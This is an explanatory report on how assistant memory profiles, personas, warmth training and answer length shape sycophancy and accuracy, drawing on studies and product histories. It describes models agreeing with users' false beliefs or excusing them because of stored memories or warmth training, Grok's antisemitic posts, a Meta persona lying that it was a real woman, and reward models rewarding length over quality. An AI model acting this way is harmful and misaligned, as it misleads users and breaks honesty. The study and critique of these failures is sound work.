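| Model | Sycophantic answers with no background | Change with conversation history | Change with memory profile |
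|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | no significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

These changes, which Jain and colleagues report with a percent sign, are percentage points because they come from a regression on a yes-or-no outcome. Gemini therefore went from excusing the user in 30% of answers to roughly 75%, a relative increase of 150%. The 16-point rise for GPT-4.1 Mini is smaller partly because that model already excused nearly three in four users.

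The profile probably had a much larger effect than the full conversations it summarised, which contained the same information and more, because it came with an instruction to personalise the answer. Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may matter more than the information about the user. Consistent with this, sycophancy still rose by 5 points for GPT-4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama when they gave the models long stretches of unrelated chat that contained nothing about the student. For Gemini and GPT-4.1 Mini, that is close to the effect of the student's real history. If the instruction is to blame, the important default is a sentence in the system prompt that users never see, rather than the memory switch in the settings.

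The study also had Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini explain policies on topics such as immigration and taxes, with and without a student's conversation history. The students rated how close each explanation came to their own views. History alone made no significant difference. But where a model had inferred a student's politics very accurately, its explanations came a quarter to half a point closer on a four-point scale than where it had inferred nothing. The shift is modest, and some of it is arguably just good communication. It is harder for the user to notice than flattery, since the model never has to say that it agrees.

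The main weakness is that the experiment didn't test a commercial memory system. Nobody outside the companies can do so, because the access they sell to developers doesn't include memory. The experiment used profiles built with a simple published method, and ChatGPT's may be better or worse. The participants were also all students, and ten quarrels are a small sample of the situations people face.

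### Memories chosen to cause trouble

PersistBench, by Pulipaka and colleagues, contains 500 test cases, each pairing a question with a list of 4 to 16 invented memories. In 200 cases, a stored belief or trait might lead the model to agree with the user on a question that deserves an objective answer. In another 200, a memory from one part of the user's life might wrongly affect the answer to a question about another, as when school experiences influence medical advice. The last 100 are controls, in which a good answer needs the memories.

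Among the 18 models tested, the median failure rate was 97% on the sycophancy cases and 53% on the leakage cases. GPT-5.2 did best, failing 59% of the sycophancy cases and 4% of the leakage cases, while Gemini 3 Pro failed every sycophancy case. Sycophancy fell substantially when the memories were removed, so the memories caused much of it.

These rates are a poor guide to how often an ordinary user would get a bad answer. One model generated pairs of memories and questions, and a search procedure varied them and kept the pairs that most reliably made other models fail. A model also failed a case if one of its three answers was bad. Pulipaka and colleagues write that the sycophancy cases "approximate deployment risk", which is hard to reconcile with how the cases were selected. The benchmark is good for comparing models and finding weak points, and six human annotators ranked eight of the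 models in much the same order as the automatic judge did.

Neither study strictly contradicts OpenAI's May 2025 statement, which was about its own product and said only that the company lacked evidence. But that statement is much less reassuring now, because GPT-4.1 Mini, which OpenAI had released a few weeks before it, was more sycophantic with a user profile than without one, as were leading models from two competitors. GPT-5.1 is the encouraging exception, since it shows that a model can have a profile of the user without excusing them more often. That result may no longer apply to ChatGPT, because OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.1 from it in March 2026 and GPT-5.2 in June, and nobody has published the same test on their successors with the new memory system.

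### A mistaken belief, from March to June

Suppose that in March someone asks ChatGPT for help with a household budget and mentions in passing, wrongly, that the stock market always recovers within a year. Some falls have taken more than a decade to make up. ChatGPT saves a note that the user is comfortable holding shares for a year at a time. The note is fine as a record of the conversation, and the judge in the study by Dash and colleagues would probably have accepted it as a paraphrase or a fair inference.

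In June, the same person asks where to keep the deposit for a house they hope to buy next summer. They don't mention shares. Without memory, the model would probably recommend a savings account, since money needed within a year shouldn't be exposed to the stock market. With memory, the system prompt includes the note from March and an instruction to tailor the answer. A sycophantic model writes that, given the user's comfort with a one-year horizon, a share fund could suit them.

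Suppose a user makes a claim in March, and in June the assistant agrees with them because it remembers that claim. The user mistakes the agreement for a second opinion. If they had repeated the claim in June, they would at least have known where the agreement came from.

Extraction was faithful, and retrieval returned a note relevant to the question. The worst failure came in the last step, when the model treated a belief as a fact. PersistBench tests this step specifically, because it gives models ready-made memories. But extraction made the failure more likely. The note recorded a false claim about the market as one of the user's preferences, which a model has good reason to respect. If the note had said that the user believed markets always recover within a year, the model would have had a false belief to correct.

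### What memory is good for

OpenAI gives the example of an underwater photographer who asks what to buy to make their flash adjust its exposure automatically. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a long generic checklist, and the photographer has to work out which parts fit together. With memory, the model's input includes details of the photographer's camera, housing and two flash units, so it names a specific part and warns that probably no single part will work with both flashes. The second answer is plainly better, and the photographer didn't have to retype the equipment list.

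Memory can also stop an assistant from giving advice that a person can't use. A vegetarian shouldn't have to mention their diet every time they ask for a week of meals, and someone who sleeps badly without air conditioning shouldn't have to say so when booking a hotel in Singapore. Someone with a disability or a complicated illness has more to gain, since they would otherwise have to explain it again in every chat.

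OpenAI tests whether ChatGPT's memory carries useful context forward, follows preferences and keeps up with the passage of time, and it reports that the June 2026 version improved on all three. These are the company's own tests, with prompts designed to need memory for a good answer. They don't measure whether an assistant becomes too agreeable with people it has a profile of, or when it should leave a memory unused. A team that judged the new system by these three scores could make it more sycophantic and see only improvement. OpenAI may well run other tests, but it used these to explain what good memory looks like.

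PersistBench provides an independent measure of usefulness through control cases, in which a good answer needs the memories. The median model failed to make full use of them in 16.5% of these cases, and Claude Opus 4.5 in only 2%. Models that used memories well were only slightly more likely to misuse them. This suggests that companies could improve models' use of memories and reduce misuse at the same time, although no model tested was excellent at both.

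### Remedies and what they cost

Since May 2026, ChatGPT users have been able to tap an icon below an answer to see which saved memories, past chats and custom instructions helped personalise it. Subscribers may also see files and emails. Users can then correct or delete a source, or mark it as irrelevant. In the house-deposit example, this would have let the user trace the advice back to March.

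However, the list only helps people who already suspect something and tap to see it. In the small privacy experiment described earlier, none of the ten participants looked for controls behind a profile icon. OpenAI also says that the list may not show every factor that shaped a response. Jain and colleagues propose making the profile more visible by pinning it to the top of the screen and noting in each answer which details were used. This would clutter a recipe, but it seems worth the space for advice on money, health or a quarrel.

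A second approach is to filter memories before they reach the model. Pulipaka and colleagues tried passing on only memories whose meaning was close enough to the question. The strictest setting cut the average failure rate on sycophancy from 88% to 14% and on leakage from 50% to zero, but it also raised failures on the control cases from 20% to 97%, so it had almost eliminated memory. Letting a second model choose the memories had smaller effects. Leakage fell from 50% to 31% and failures on the controls rose only from 19% to 27%, but sycophancy barely changed. That makes sense, because a person's belief about shares is relevant to a question about savings, so a relevance filter will let it through.

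Better instructions helped more evenly. Telling the model to use memories in every answer led to more failures of one kind, while telling it to ignore them unless strictly necessary led to more of the other. An automated search for good wording produced the best compromise, an instruction to sort memories by relevance and never treat the user's beliefs or preferences as fact. Such an instruction is easy to add, but Pulipaka and colleagues think that instructions aren't enough and that the surest protection is not to store the troublesome memories.

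Dash and colleagues describe a tool that warns users what a message could reveal and suggests a rewording before the message reaches the assistant. For example, it turns "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into a general question about strategies for quitting. In their tests, more than 94% of the rewritten questions no longer tied the sensitive detail to the person. This protects privacy, but it removes the personal details that would help the assistant tailor its advice, and few people are likely to put up with suggested edits to every message.

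Companies could also check for flattery by giving a model the same request with and without a user's profile and seeing whether the verdict changes. If the model answers "Was I wrong?" with yes without the profile but no with it, and the profile contains nothing about the quarrel, the model is flattering the user. Jain and colleagues suggest that an assistant might do this during a conversation, though answering twice would be expensive. Running the check before release would cost little, and only OpenAI, Google and Anthropic can run it on their real memory systems.

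### What people take "it remembers me" to mean

When a friend remembers that you dislike your job, you assume they have thought about it. An assistant with memory has a line of text about the job in its input, and may have nothing about the two weeks when you loved it. Whether users recognise this difference is not well studied. OpenAI doesn't make it clearer by writing of ChatGPT "knowing you" and calling a background process that summarises chats "dreaming".

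*When AI seems to know you better than you know yourself*, an essay in the University of Melbourne's Pursuit, describes a review of the year that ChatGPT gave the writer. The review drew three themes from 909 conversations and came with a picture of objects from the writer's life, including a stethoscope and a mug of peppermint tea. The writer found it uncomfortably accurate, but was later troubled by having immediately accepted a pattern drawn from old chats as if it were a considered verdict.

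This is only one person's account, but other users have also found such descriptions accurate. Jain and colleagues asked two of their models to describe each student's personality from the two weeks of chats, and the students mostly rated the descriptions somewhat or very accurate. The study found no sign that understanding a student better made a model a better judge of their quarrels. How well a model had understood a student's personality made no significant difference to how often it told them they had done nothing wrong.

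## Persona: name, character and warmth

Memory also affects what users think of an assistant's personality. Simo writes that, according to OpenAI's research, users find ChatGPT attentive when it remembers something relevant, and impersonal or awkward when it forgets or brings up a memory at the wrong moment. Personality is part of an assistant's persona, the name, character and tone with which it presents itself. Companies create these in different ways, and users can change some far more easily than others.

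### What a persona consists of

The name is the simplest part. The company picks one and trains the model, or instructs it in the system prompt, to give that name when asked who it is. A bank that builds a service on Claude could call the assistant Anna. A user can ask the assistant to use another name, but that changes little else.

Character is the set of traits, such as curiosity or a readiness to disagree, that a model shows consistently across conversations. It comes mostly from post-training. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) describes what developers call character or persona training, which changes how a model communicates but not its general identity as an AI assistant. The paper also says that companies reveal little about how they do this. Users can't retrain the model, but they can ask it to play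 somebody else for a while.

Tone is how warm, formal or playful the wording is. Both training and the system prompt can set it. OpenAI's *Shaping your agent’s personality* tells outside developers to define tone and level of detail in their instructions to the model. ChatGPT users can change the tone from a menu or by asking.

Tone is hard to separate from content. OpenAI tells users on a help page that a personality preset changes only how ChatGPT communicates, not its abilities or safety rules. But on the same page it says that the Candid preset will point out risks and gaps, and that Friendly will set out trade-offs and sometimes ask a clarifying question. Someone who asks whether to quit their job might hear about a risk under Candid and get a question back under Friendly.

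Even the verdicts in OpenAI's sample answers vary a little between personas. Asked whether a person could teach a raccoon to use a tennis racket, Candid begins with "not really", Efficient with "Possible but limited" and the default with "Technically… maybe". This may be chance, since a model rarely answers the same way twice. A difference like this would matter more if a user asked whether to see a doctor about a mole.

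### The withdrawal, return and retirement of GPT-4o

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for more than a year, and many people liked its warm, chatty manner. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 for all logged-in users and removed GPT-4o from the menu. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours, after overwhelming requests from paying customers. By 12 August, all paid users had GPT-4o back in the menu. Nathan Lambert's *Lecture 13*, part of a course on post-training, quotes Altman as saying that people's attachment to particular AI models felt "different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier technology.

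Although the name "ChatGPT" hadn't changed, people protested the loss of a character and tone known only by a version number. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some Plus and Pro subscribers had also wanted more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to the new model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's style and warmth.

OpenAI gave that explanation on 29 January 2026, when it announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Its reasons were that newer models had better personalities and more ways to adjust them, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. Users protested again, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that this was partly because they found the newer model cold by comparison.

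The 0.1% figure is a poor measure of how many people wanted GPT-4o. Since August, only paying customers had been able to select it, and most ChatGPT users don't pay. Those who did pay had to choose it from the menu over the default. ChatGPT had more than 800 million users by Simo's count in November 2025, so 0.1% could still mean several hundred thousand people a day.

OpenAI also gave GPT-4o's users only 15 days' notice of its retirement. When it released GPT-5.1 in November, it had given subscribers three months before it would remove GPT-5 and promised "plenty of advance notice" of future retirements.

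OpenAI suggested the Friendly preset and the new warmth control to people who would miss GPT-4o. Both settings adjust the tone of a different model. They may produce similar phrases, but they can't reproduce GPT-4o's character, which came from its own training. OpenAI initially retired GPT-4o only from ChatGPT, so developers could still use it in their own products.

There was also a good argument for retiring GPT-4o. In April 2025, OpenAI had to undo an update that had made the model too flattering. Even without that update, some of what people valued in the model may not have been good for them. OpenAI had to weigh what users plainly wanted against what might serve them better. It published no study of how people attached to GPT-4o fared afterwards.

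### Warmer defaults, presets and sliders

While it was deciding what to do about GPT-4o, OpenAI kept adjusting the personality that users got if they chose nothing.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 arrives with a "clear, neutral" default and four presets: Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd |
| 15 August 2025 | The default becomes warmer, after users found it too reserved |
| 12 November 2025 | GPT-5.1 is "warmer by default", and OpenAI adds Professional, Candid and Quirky |
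| 19 December 2025 | Users can ask for more or less warmth and enthusiasm |
| 22 January 2026 | The default becomes more conversational |
| 10 February 2026 | The default becomes more measured |
| March 2026 | OpenAI retires the Nerdy preset |

In November, OpenAI renamed Listener to Friendly and Robot to Efficient. The new names describe tones rather than characters, and "Friendly" doesn't suggest, as "Listener" did, that something is listening. As background to the update, Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025) noted that users had openly rebelled when the personality changed.

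With the August change, OpenAI described warmth as small acknowledgements, such as "Good question" or a brief mention of the user's circumstances. It distinguished this from sycophancy, which it defined as excessive flattery that can feel insincere, and reported that its internal tests had found no increase in sycophancy. That definition leaves out an important case, in which an assistant misleads a user by kindly and sincerely agreeing with their mistake, without excessive flattery. OpenAI did not make clear in its note whether the tests covered this.

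The examples in OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025) suggest why warmth matters. In one, a user who spilled coffee before a meeting asks whether everyone thought they were an idiot. GPT-5 answers that most people "probably didn't think that", mentions research on how much we overestimate the attention others pay us, and recommends keeping a stain remover and a spare top at work. GPT-5.1 Thinking, which OpenAI presents as warmer and more empathetic, answers "no, they didn't" and adds that anyone who noticed probably respected the user for carrying on.

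The second answer is more comforting and more certain about something the model couldn't know, and it leaves out the stain remover. This example can't establish that warmth caused the differences, because OpenAI picked it to show off the new tone and the two models differ in other ways. Testing that requires changing a model's warmth while holding the rest as steady as possible.

### What warmth training did to accuracy

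Ibrahim and colleagues trained five models released in 2024 to sound warmer: GPT-4o, two sizes of Meta's Llama, Mistral Small and Qwen-32b. They started with 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations that users had shared publicly. They had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 answers in them to sound warmer while keeping the same content, then trained each model on the rewritten answers. Human raters confirmed that the resulting models seemed warmer.

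An earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), includes the rewriting instructions. The rewrites had to be empathetic, reassuring and informal, and use "we", as if the assistant were talking to a trusted friend. They also had to leave out emoji and most greetings, and keep every factual detail the same.

The researchers tested the original and warm models on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models got between 4% and 35% of the answers wrong, depending on the test. The warm models' error rate was 8.6 percentage points higher on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. Across all models and tests, warmth training raised the error rate by 7.43 points.

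The researchers also added a sentence or two to the questions, such as a remark about the user's mood or a statement of a mistaken belief. In one example, a user is feeling down and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model explains that it is a sphere, while the warm one sympathises and agrees that it is flat.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors from warmth training |
|---|---|
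| The question alone | 7.43 points |
| Deference or admiration towards the model | 5.24 points |
| Sadness | 11.9 points |
| A false belief | 11 points |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

Happiness, anger and closeness to the model did not significantly change the gap. Sadness changed it more than any other single mood or attitude, which is worrying because sad people are probably more likely than most to want a warm assistant.

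Ibrahim and colleagues report a larger increase in their summary, of 10 to 30 points. The average increase on each of the four tests is below 10 points, so that range presumably reflects particular models or the harder versions of the questions. The averages are still bad, and they are a better guide to the typical effect of warmth training.

To check whether any extra training would have damaged the models, the researchers trained three of them on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, direct and emotionally neutral. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better, with changes in error rates ranging from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. The warm models also wrote shorter answers, averaging 734 characters against 877, but adjusting for length only reduced the effect to 6.99 points. Four of the five warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge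 and mathematics, and all five refused harmful requests at similar rates, so a company that relied on those tests would have missed the problem.

The study can't fully separate a friendly tone from a habit of agreeing, because the researchers asked GPT-4o for both when it rewrote the messages. They told it to validate users' feelings and reassure them. If GPT-4o softened some corrections, the models could have learned to do the same. The control with cold training doesn't rule this out, and the researchers checked only 50 of the rewritten messages. However, the warm models also made more errors on bare factual questions, which contained no feelings to validate or mistakes to correct.

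A warmth setting in a menu is probably more like a system prompt than like retraining. Ibrahim and colleagues also tested warmth instructions in a system prompt, using three of the original models. The effects were smaller and less consistent than with retraining, but accuracy still fell by up to 14 points for Qwen and 12 for the larger Llama when the user stated a false belief.

It is uncertain how far this applies to the assistants of late 2026, because companies now use more elaborate training, which may reward warmth and accuracy together. One somewhat encouraging result comes from the study by Jain and colleagues, where a memory profile did not make GPT-5.1 significantly more sycophantic, even though OpenAI had made that model warmer by default. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could find out for their own products by giving warm and neutral versions the same questions, including some from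 users who are sad and mistaken.

### What people gain from a warm assistant

Warmth can benefit users. De Freitas and colleagues found in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025) that talking to a companion chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. Feeling heard helped explain the effect. In *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (2024), Yin, Jia and Wakslak found that messages written by AI made people feel more heard than messages written by other people, but the benefit shrank when recipients knew that AI had written the message.

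These results are mostly short-term, and we can't infer the effects of months of use from comfort after one conversation. OpenAI and MIT ran a four-week trial partly for that reason. But many people use an assistant only occasionally, when they're having a hard time, and for them the short-term benefit may matter most.

A reader who commented on Simo's post described ChatGPT as something like a friend. They wrote that its support, including at three in the morning, gave them more patience for other people and strengthened their human relationships. One comment proves little, but it suggests that attachment to an assistant doesn't always displace human company.

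People may also tell a machine things they would keep from a person. In *It's only a computer* (2014), Lucas and colleagues had people talk about themselves to an animated interviewer. Those who believed a computer controlled it were less afraid to disclose things, and showed more sadness, than those who believed a person did. That could be valuable when someone needs to talk about drinking or debt. But the finding is a reason to let people know they are talking to software, and it doesn't require the assistant to seem human.

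The sensible aim is an assistant that is both kind and correct. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the responses of skilled therapists. A good doctor can tell a frightened patient that they are wrong about a treatment without being cold. It is still unclear whether models can learn to do this reliably.

### Human names, "I" and other human-like cues

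Warmth, a human name, a voice and the word "I" can each make software seem like a person. A common worry is that these cues lead people to trust an assistant more than it deserves, or to credit it with understanding it doesn't have. The evidence for this is mixed.

In the best-known experiment that used a name, Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014, *The Mind in the Machine*) put people in a driving simulator. Some had an ordinary car, some had a car that could steer itself, and others had the same self-driving car with a name (Iris), a gender and a voice. People trusted Iris more than the nameless self-driving car. But Iris also had a gender and a voice, so we can't tell what effect the name had on its own.

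In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn and colleagues (2024) showed 2,165 Americans answers from a simulated chatbot, either as text or as text with speech. The chatbot called itself either "I" or "the system". Adding speech made the chatbot seem more human and its information seem more accurate. Using "I" raised ratings of accuracy and lowered ratings of risk in only one of the situations tested. Removing "I" from an assistant's vocabulary would therefore be awkward and have an uncertain benefit, while voice modes may deserve more attention than they get.

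*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes on Engagement and Trust Globally* (Schimmelpfennig et al., 2025) reports two experiments in which 3,500 people in ten countries held real conversations with a chatbot. More human-like designs made the chatbot seem more human but did not raise trust or engagement across the board. A design that increased the trust people reported in Brazil could have the opposite effect in Japan. When people judged how human the chatbot was, they paid more attention to how well the conversation flowed and whether the chatbot seemed to understand their point of view than to whether it might be conscious.

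This last finding suggests that people attribute understanding to an assistant mainly because it converses well, and no company will make it converse worse on purpose. Removing a human name might therefore change little for the average user. But the people most at risk from a human-like persona may be few and unusual, so an average can hide large effects on them.

### Grok and Big sis Billie

Two scandals from the summer of 2025 are often blamed on persona. In both, persona was only part of what went wrong.

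Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X. In early July 2025, xAI added a line to its system prompt telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI removed the line and apologised. It blamed a change, live for 16 hours, to the code that supplied Grok's instructions. xAI said the harmful instructions told Grok to be blunt without fear of offending people, match the tone and context of the post it was answering, and keep its replies engaging.

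xAI's choice of a blunt persona was defensible. A blunt assistant can tell someone that their business plan is hopeless without making antisemitic remarks. The instruction to match other people's posts was a separate mistake, because it let anyone who posted hatred get a hateful reply. xAI also lacked a rule or filter strong enough to prevent this under any persona, and it took too long to notice the problem. But the persona instructions were also harmful, because "politically incorrect" describes which claims to make as well as how to make them. xAI had therefore included a political stance in what looked like an instruction about tone.

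The other case involves "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot presented as a confident older sister, which Reuters reported on in August 2025. Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old New Jersey man who had been cognitively impaired since a stroke, exchanged romantic messages with it on Facebook Messenger. The chatbot repeatedly told him it was a real woman and gave him an address in New York. In March 2025, he set out to visit, fell on the way and died of his injuries.

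Meta chose the name, the sisterly character and the flirtatious tone. The chatbot's claim to be real was dishonest, and a rule could have prevented it without changing the name Billie or the character. Meta showed a notice that AI had generated the messages, but according to Reuters the chatbot's first few texts pushed it off the screen. Some laws on companion chatbots now require clearer reminders.

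The persona made the lie more likely and more dangerous. Someone will eventually ask a flirtatious character with a human name whether she is real, and she can't answer honestly without breaking character. The experiments on human-like cues mostly measure averages among healthy adults, so they would not have detected the danger to a man in Wongbandue's condition.

Reuters also obtained internal Meta standards that allowed chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. Allowing these conversations was a content policy decision, and it would have been wrong whether or not the chatbot had a name.

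### Whether presets make the user responsible

xAI alone chose Grok's instructions, but when users pick a persona from a menu, they may seem responsible for the results. Simo argues that having millions of versions of ChatGPT is far better than having OpenAI decide what intelligence should sound like for everyone. This is right on matters of taste, where a person who selects Cynical can't reasonably complain about being teased.

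The argument is weaker for effects that users can't see. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* explains the warmth control with two sample answers about preparing for a job interview. The warmer one opens with "You've got this" and recommends strong stories, practice and curiosity. The less warm one also recommends researching the company and confirming the arrangements. OpenAI promises that turning warmth down will keep answers equally long and complete, but makes no such promise about turning it up, and the page doesn't mention accuracy. A user who picks "More" has agreed to a friendlier tone, but hasn't accepted a higher risk of wrong medical information if no one told them about it.

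Presets also affect people who don't select them, as happened with the goblin metaphors from the Nerdy preset. OpenAI explains that later training can reuse a model's own answers and so strengthen the habit. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy preset, but it used these metaphors more than GPT-5.4 did without the preset. Goblin metaphors are harmless, but a habit of reassuring people could spread the same way.

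Simo accepts that OpenAI has to set limits. She writes that if she could edit her husband's traits, she might be tempted to make him always agree with her, which would be a bad idea. OpenAI says it had already set one such limit in October 2025, when it added a section to the Model Spec that discourages language likely to isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. It put the section at root level, so choosing a more affectionate persona can't override it.

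Below that level, the company could give users a fairer choice by testing each preset and warmth setting for errors and publishing the results beside the menu. A user who read that warmer answers were wrong more often and still chose them on a bad evening would be making their own decision.

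## Response length and formatting

When a tenant asks an assistant whether the landlord can keep the deposit to repaint the flat, the answer might be one sentence or a page with headings, bullet points and a checklist. If the tenant doesn't specify a length or format, post-training largely determines which they get. For years, the usual post-training methods pushed models towards longer, more heavily formatted answers.

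### Why training makes answers longer

People can't score every answer a model produces in training, so developers build a reward model, which is a second model that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. As Singhal, Xu and colleagues explain in *A Long Way to Go* (2023), the standard formula makes the chance that answer A beats answer B depend only on the difference between their rewards:

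P(A beats B) = σ(R(A) − R(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ is the logistic function, which gives 50% when the rewards are equal and approaches 100% as A's relative reward increases. Developers fit the reward model by finding the scores that best match the choices people made.

The formula has no term for length, but the reward model can learn to favor it from those choices. If people tend to pick the longer of two answers, the model will match their choices better by rewarding length, whatever their real reasons were. Suppose the reward ends up as quality plus 0.002 for every token (a token is a word or a piece of one). If two answers to the tenant are equally good but A is 300 tokens longer, A's reward is higher by 300 × 0.002 = 0.6. Since σ(0.6) is about 0.65, A wins about 65% of the time. B's quality would have to be 0.6 higher for each answer to win half the time.

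The next stage of training can amplify a 65% preference for longer responses, because it repeatedly adjusts the assistant towards whatever raises the reward, and adding sentences is easier than being right more often. The main limit on this is a penalty for drifting too far from the model's earlier behaviour.

Singhal and colleagues measured how far this went by training Llama-7B, a small open model, on three sets of preferences and comparing its answers before and after.

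| Source of the preferences | Average tokens before | Average tokens after | Share of the reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| People judging answers to general questions | 100 | 230 | 2% |
| Upvotes on technical answers | 203 | 257 | 53% |
| Machine-made preferences about conversations | 59 | 94 | 27% |

The last column comes from comparing answers of similar length. On the general questions, almost all of the improvement in reward came from longer answers.

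The researchers then replaced the reward model with a score based only on length, which was highest at a target length and fell as answers got longer or shorter. On the general questions, language model judges preferred the resulting answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for training with the original reward model. On the conversations, the figures were 64% with the length score and 63% with the original reward model.

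This result reflects badly on the reward models, but it doesn't mean the judges were simply counting words. On the general questions, picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% of the time, and the model trained on length alone averaged just 118 tokens, about half as many as the ordinary one. Singhal and colleagues think the penalty for drifting from the starting model may have forced the length-trained model to become more descriptive as its answers grew longer, since padding would have taken it too far. Length is often a sign of content, so rewarding it becomes a problem when the reward keeps rising after an answer has nothing more to add.

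Attempts to remove the bias had mixed results. One was to balance the preference data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. This worked very well for the technical answers. The trained model averaged 148 tokens instead of 257, and the judges preferred its answers 57% of the time. For the general questions, once the data was balanced, the reward model predicted people's choices only 52.6% of the time, barely better than guessing. It had apparently been relying mostly on length.

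These experiments date from 2023 and used a small model, and companies now use much more elaborate training. But people still seem to like long answers. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes votes by users of the company's chat application, which occasionally showed them two answers mid-conversation and asked which was better. An answer 2,000 tokens longer than the other won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. The remaining votes included ties.

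At 0.002 per token, an answer 2,000 tokens longer would win 98% of the time, so the worked example overstates the effect of length for gaps that large. With Scale AI's figures, the same formula gives roughly 0.0004 to 0.0006 per token, depending on how one treats ties, and an answer 300 tokens longer would then win only about 53% to 55% of the time. That range may be too low, because the first few hundred extra tokens probably matter more than the last few hundred. The longer answers may also have been better.

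Scale AI's users liked formatting too. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, often returned plain text without headings or lists, and both scored higher once Scale AI corrected for this. Users also preferred answers that took longer to load, and Scale AI suggests that people may take the wait as a sign of careful thought. This preference seems to conflict with OpenAI's observation, when it cut thinking time, that users prefer faster responses.

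### Correcting the rankings for length

Public rankings of models also favoured longer answers, and their organisers found ways to correct for this. One ranking, AlpacaEval, has a language model compare each competitor's answers to 805 requests with those of a fixed baseline model. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that this ranking was easy to game. They told the baseline model to be either as concise as possible, while including everything necessary, or as detailed as possible. Its concise answers beat its ordinary ones 22.9% of the time, while its detailed answers did so 64.3% of the time.

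Their correction is a regression on which model wrote the answer, how hard the request was, and how much longer one answer was than the other. After fitting it, they set the length term to zero and recalculate the win rate to estimate what the judge would have preferred had the lengths been equal. The range of the baseline model's win rates then narrows to between 41.9% and 51.6%. The concise answers still do worse than the ordinary ones, so either the correction is incomplete or the concise answers left out something useful.

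Chatbot Arena ranks models using votes from people who compare answers from two anonymous models. *Does style matter?* (2024), by LMSYS, the group that ran Chatbot Arena, corrected the ranking for length, headings, bold text and lists. It measured the difference in each feature as a share of the two answers' total, because 20 extra tokens matter more when added to a 20-token answer than to a 500-token one. Length had about eight times the effect of lists, the next most important feature. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini fell from sixth place to eleventh and Grok-2-mini from sixth to eighteenth, while Claude 3 Opus rose from sixteenth to tenth.

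LMSYS warned that its analysis was observational. A model that shows its working on a hard problem will write more and may also be right more often, so correcting for length could unfairly lower its score.

Such corrections have since become routine. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to emoji and emotional tone, and LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena* lists the style-corrected ranking as the default view in October 2026. But according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, in August 2025 the organisers went back to uncorrected scores for models that search the web, because style affected votes differently there. The effect of length on approval varies with the kind of question.

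Correcting a ranking for length doesn't change users' preference for longer answers. If a company compares two versions of its assistant by thumbs-up clicks or preferred answers, its results will still reflect that preference unless it makes a similar adjustment in its own tests. The preference matters more if people don't reliably penalize mistakes, and *Style Over Substance*, a 2025 paper on how people and models judge answers, reports that answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short.

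### What longer answers do to confidence

A long answer could still be good for readers if it helped them judge whether to believe it. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested this with 301 people in the United States in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. Each participant saw 40 questions, each with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The questions were a mix of trivia and hard multiple-choice questions on subjects such as science. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o. The researchers chose questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, and the models got between 50% and 63% of them right.

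In the first experiment, participants read the models' default explanations. To measure how well participants could tell right answers from wrong ones, the researchers calculated how often a participant gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. Participants scored about 59% to 60%, while the models' internal probabilities scored 75% to 78%. The models therefore contained useful information about their own reliability that the default explanations didn't convey.

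The second experiment, with 179 of the participants, used explanations of three lengths, and at each length the model was told to sound sure, somewhat sure or not sure. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest version gave the answer and a level of confidence without reasons, in about nine words.

Participants were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in those with none. But longer explanations didn't make them better at telling right answers from wrong. They scored 54% with the long explanations and 57% with the nine-word versions, a difference that could easily be chance. On the multiple-choice questions, where participants also gave their own answers, they mostly agreed with the model and were right about as often as it was.

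The models wrote the long explanations when they were given no instruction about length. In this study, then, the default length produced more confidence than a shorter one would have, and the extra confidence was unjustified.

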